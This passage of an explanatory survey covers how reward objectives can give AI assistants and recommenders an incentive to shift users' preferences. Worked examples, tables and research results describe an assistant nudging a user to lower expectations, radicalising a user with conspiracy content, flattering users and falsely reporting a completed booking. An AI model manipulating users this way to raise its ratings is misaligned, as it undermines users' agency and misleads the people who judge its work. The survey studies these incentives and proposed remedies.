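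|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the user at each moment | rewards changes that make later moments score higher |
| Final reward | the user at the end, looking back over everything | rewards any change that improves the last verdict |
| Initial reward | the user at the start | gives no credit for making the user easier to please, but can lock in the first tastes |
| Natural shifts reward | the user as they would have become without the assistant | allows for ordinary growth, but gives no credit for improving on it |
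| Constrained real-time reward | the user at each moment | forbids any plan that changes how tastes develop, for better or worse |
| Myopic reward | the user now, about this step only | ignores influence that pays off later, permits influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | one version of the user that the designer picks | permits whatever scores well by that version's standard |
| ParetoUD | every version the user could become | permits influence only if every version finds the plan at least as good as inaction |

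"UD" stands for unambiguously desirable, the condition in the last row. "Pareto" means that the assistant picks a plan that meets this condition, and that no other plan meeting it is better for one version and at least as good for the others.

Here is how different judges would score three plans in the ratings example, now that the nudge changes the user's tastes:

| Who judges | Help every day | Nudge on day 1, then help | Help for nine days, nudge on day 10 |
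|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's self | 60 | 106 | 61 |
| The initial self | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| The final self | 60 | 106 | 106 |
| The nudged self, for every plan | 110 | 106 | 106 |

Nudging scores 106, against 60 without it, under real-time reward, which uses the user's preferences on each day to evaluate that day. If the user's initial preferences are used for every day, nudging scores 56 and not nudging still scores 60. Final reward, which uses the user's final preferences for every day, is the most permissive of nudging, because a nudge on the last evening raises the user's opinion of all ten days. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. They compare recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to real-time reward.

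These figures use the user's verdict at the end of each day. The paper's definition uses the tastes the user has when each step begins, so the first day would score 2 and the total would be 101. Nudging early still scores highest under real-time reward. But a myopic assistant's choice would depend on who judges the nudge. It would help if the original user did, because helping scores 6 and nudging 2, and it would nudge if the flattered user did, because nudging then scores 7.

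The nudged user also prefers the plan without a nudge, as the bottom row shows. Both versions of the user value a day of help 4 points above a nudge, so both would rather have ten days of help. An assistant maximising real-time reward nudges anyway, because the nudge moves the user to a state in which all the numbers are higher. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which one version scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the other scores them at 25 and 20. To maximise real-time reward, the assistant would choose influence at every step but the last, although both versions prefer inaction.

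They also prove that this kind of incentive is hard to avoid over long periods. Suppose the user has two possible sets of tastes and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time reward favours the change once the assistant plans far enough ahead. Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem and can even encourage influence. For example, a myopic recommender shows clickbait because it ignores the loss of trust that a recommender planning further ahead would take into account.

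### Where each answer goes wrong

Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, he gives the assistant a score of 10 if it leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy content. Seeing this content once makes him a believer, and he then scores more of it at 100. Over three steps, showing it every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. An assistant that maximizes real-time reward, the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, would therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

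The initial reward objective protects Bob if the assistant meets him before he becomes a believer. If it meets him afterwards, the same objective rewards it for keeping him a believer, and even for drawing him back if he changes his mind. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more.

An assistant that follows the user's initial preferences can also have a reason to change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he would hate being one. Under initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although once he is a poet he scores every step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

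Under ParetoUD, the assistant doesn't influence Bob or Derek. It can still influence a user when all versions of that user agree, as with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. But such agreement is rare. When Diana is tired on the couch, she doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her, but once she is up and energised, she wants it to push her. Because tired Diana objects, the trainer does nothing under ParetoUD.

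ParetoUD can also be too permissive, because it compares each plan only with having no assistant. Suppose a nudged user comes to like nudges and scores a day of nudging at 14 and a day of help at 11, while a day without the assistant is worth 0 to both the original and the nudged user. Nudging every day for ten days is then worth 20 to the original user and 140 to the nudged one. Both totals are above zero, and any plan with more help is worse for the nudged user. ParetoUD therefore allows daily nudging, even though ten days of help would have been worth 60 to the original user.

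### Why the numbers can't settle it

Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, with the same actions, scores and transitions, but it involves exercise instead of conspiracy theories. Many people would still want the assistant to get Diana to exercise but not to influence Bob. No objective based only on the numbers can produce both results. A fuller description could distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information from people in practice.

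A defender of real-time reward might reply that Bob's scores must be wrong, and that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for him, he should score it far below −100. But he would then be choosing his score to outweigh his later self's, and his later self could respond by raising his own score, and so on without end. Adding the two selves' scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

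Another approach is to use the preferences the user would have if they were fully informed and free of bias. The true reward for the DeepMind personal assistant was defined by something similar, the user's idealised preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such preferences are available, even if they exist. No known method reliably removes people's biases from their feedback, and nobody can give a person perfect knowledge and then ask what they want. Their own comparison makes the problem easier by assuming that the designer already knows the reward function of every version of the user, but the versions still disagree.

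Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. If designers insist on benefits that every version of the user accepts, the assistant might hardly do anything, but if they decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable, it might influence people in ways they don't want. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose tastes change without having a theory of how to do it.

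### Giving no credit for changed tastes

A designer can make part of this decision by specifying which features of the user the assistant must not use as a means to an end. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such features delicate, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since it might be unethical for a designer even to rank them.

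A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate feature. Let Z be that feature, and let ā be a default action. An ordinary agent scores action a by U(a, Zₐ), the total reward when Z develops as it would after a. The path-specific agent uses

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the total reward from a when Z develops as it would have after the default. In the ratings example, the assistant scores the work it would do after a nudge by the tastes of a user it had never nudged, so it helps.

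Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent does take the short way, because it still responds to changes it didn't cause. Similarly, an assistant with such an objective would adapt to a user whose tastes had changed, but would have no reason to change them itself.

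The method needs a baseline for how Z would have developed, and the researchers suggest three:

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen if a trusted policy acted instead. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulator.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the feature usually changes.
- A fixed baseline holds the feature at its present value, which works if little change is likely.

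Several remedies from earlier sections are versions of this idea with different baselines. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function fixed, the counterfactual agent uses a hypothetical safe policy, and decoupled approval draws its baseline from the assistant's own policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of them must also assume what they call stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate feature are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable feature to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

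They tested the method in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. With each of the three baselines, readers' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But the drift didn't stop, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people their favourite topics, which strengthens those interests whether or not the recommender is rewarded for this. If the article that most interests a reader would also radicalise them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show it.

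The method also requires somebody to draw the causal diagram and observe the user's beliefs. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't generally identify the effects the method needs, so designers have to add assumptions or work in a simulator. The method would also remove the incentive for good influence along with the bad. For example, a language tutor that got no credit for results achieved by changing what the student knows would have no incentive to teach.

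### Penalising shifts in preference

A penalty can discourage influence that happens as a side effect, which a path-specific objective doesn't do. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting before deployment how a recommender would change people's preferences. They train a model on past users' choices, use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new system, and compare the result with shifts they consider safe.

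They use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude, since people change their minds all the time. The second is how preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for the user's natural development. At each step, the penalised recommender maximises

v(uₜ) + ν₁ v(u₀) + ν₂ v(u′ₜ)

where v is how much the item the user chose is worth to someone with the given preferences. The user's actual preferences are uₜ, their initial ones are u₀, and u′ₜ are those they would have had under the random recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the two safe standards count.

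The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences they knew. These are the average totals over 1,000 runs, with equal weights in the penalised versions:

| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By the random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
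| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender satisfied users by changing their preferences so that they liked choices their original selves would have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. When the researchers trained both long-horizon versions on their learned model of users instead of the true one, the penalised version again scored far higher on the sum of the three measures, 15.52 to 3.36. The learned model overrated the unpenalised recommender, predicting a sum of 7.17, but it ranked the two correctly.

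The penalised recommenders were trained on this same sum, so their high scores are better evidence that the training works than that the sum is the right objective. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would be rewarded, and they can't guarantee that real people's preferences change in the same way.

A penalty reduces the gain from influence but can leave the incentive in place. In the ratings example, suppose the user's tastes would not have changed without the assistant. With equal weights, nudging scores 106 + 56 + 56 = 218 and helping scores 180, so the assistant still nudges. If the weight on the changed user's score stays at 1, the other two weights would have to add up to more than 11.5 for helping to score higher, because the original user loses only 4 points from the nudge while the changed user gains 46.

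A personal assistant also lacks an obvious natural baseline. An assistant that booked trips at random would still change its user's tastes, just as random articles shifted readers' interests in the news simulator. A developer could study people who have no assistant, but they may differ from those who choose to have one.

### Philosophers on changing selves

Whether a preference should count may depend on how the user came to have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available through a process the person doesn't control, and he distinguishes this from deliberately cultivating a taste. An assistant that nudges a user to expect less produces something very like an adaptive preference. On Elster's view, the user's later contentment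 would be poor evidence that the assistant had served them well.

Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that adaptive preferences can be rational if the person endorses them on reflection. Someone who can no longer run and comes to love swimming isn't deceiving themselves. Endorsement is a weaker safeguard when an assistant caused the change, because the assistant could also have shaped the reflection. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would readily endorse his new tastes.

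Elster had earlier written about Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he could hear the Sirens. Alice asked her assistant for much the same thing. Her case is harder because Ulysses knew when the danger would be over, whereas Alice set no date for her request to end. She might have recovered her health or decided, on reflection, to give up the diet.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) casts doubt on whether a person's initial self can judge such a change. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach a person something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Paul argues that a person can't work out beforehand, in the usual way, how much such an experience will be worth to them. She suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant that asks permission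 before changing someone's tastes would therefore sometimes be asking a question the person can't yet answer, but it could still ask whether they want to make that discovery.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should give weight to the values of their past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted average. With fixed weights, this rule favours helping in the original ratings example, because both versions of the user prefer ten days of help by 4 points. In the variant where the nudged user comes to love nudges, the original user scores daily help at 60 and daily nudging at 20, while the nudged user scores them at 110 and 140. The rule then favours nudging if the nudged user has more than four-sevenths of the weight.

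Pettigrew wrote about people choosing for themselves. An assistant that chooses for someone can also influence the weights given to that person's different selves. If each self were weighted by how long it lasted, an assistant that changed the person's preferences on the first day would give nearly all the weight to the self with the changed preferences. The weights would have to be independent of what the assistant does, which again requires a baseline.

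### What separates manipulation from teaching

One approach is to consider whether the assistant intended the change. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a formal account of intention, under which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility. The causal diagram must therefore contain the same kind of path as for an instrumental goal. If an assistant recommends a film and the user comes to love westerns, the assistant did not intend this unless the new taste served its objective.

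A test based on intention excludes accidental influence, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from teaching. A tutor that is rewarded for its student's exam results also intends to change what the student believes.

Other accounts look at how a preference was changed. In 2018, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described online manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. A teacher can usually explain what they are doing without making it less effective. The nudge that lowers expectations would probably stop working if the assistant added that it had sent the message to get better ratings. Designers can therefore ask whether an influence would still work if the assistant disclosed it. This test is imperfect, because advertisements can work even on people who know the ads are meant to influence them.

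On a related view, legitimate persuasion gives people reasons they can assess, while manipulation bypasses their judgement. This explains why the false report of a completed booking is wrong even if the user would have been happy with the result. The view is less helpful in Diana's case, because her trainer's encouragement works partly by changing her mood, yet she may be glad of it.

A user could also say in advance which changes they would welcome. Someone who asks an assistant to help them enjoy vegetables wants it to influence their tastes, and a designer who forbids all such influence overrides that request. The dynamic-reward model can't express these wishes directly, because its reward functions score events but not changes from one set of tastes to another. Carroll and colleagues (2024) list this as a limitation and suggest extending the model. Even with that extension, the assistant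 might influence which changes the user wants, so it would matter when and how the user had asked for them.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

All these proposals try to find the right preferences to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about these but can't replace them. For example, a thumbs-up for a flattering message is some evidence about what the user values, but it doesn't make flattery valuable.

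They also distinguish judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A user can rate a message as excellent entertainment and still wish the assistant had finished the tax return. They want designers to work out what social role an assistant should have, and which standards for that role people with different values could agree on, rather than try to match preferences. If the role ruled out flattering users for better ratings, the assistant wouldn't do it even if the user came to enjoy the flattery. This deals with Bob and the nudge more directly than choosing which of his selves' preferences should count.

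*Constructive Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people form preferences. If people partly construct their preferences while dealing with an assistant, high satisfaction can't show whether the assistant respected their agency or succeeded by shaping what they wanted. People also have preferences at several levels, from tonight's craving to a lifelong commitment, and an objective of satisfying "the user's preferences" doesn't specify which level should take priority.

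A reward function doesn't have to represent preferences in a narrow sense. The 2024 paper on changing reward functions points out that it can also represent instructions, interests, wellbeing or values, though it may have to take the whole history into account. Using values instead of preferences changes what the reward represents, but designers would still have to choose which values count, because people's values also change and an assistant could influence them.

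A second difficulty is that someone still has to judge whether the assistant has kept to its role, and the assistant can mislead both users and AI graders. Still, a standard for the role has an advantage over the user's satisfaction because people can write it before the assistant interacts with the user, and influencing that user won't change it.
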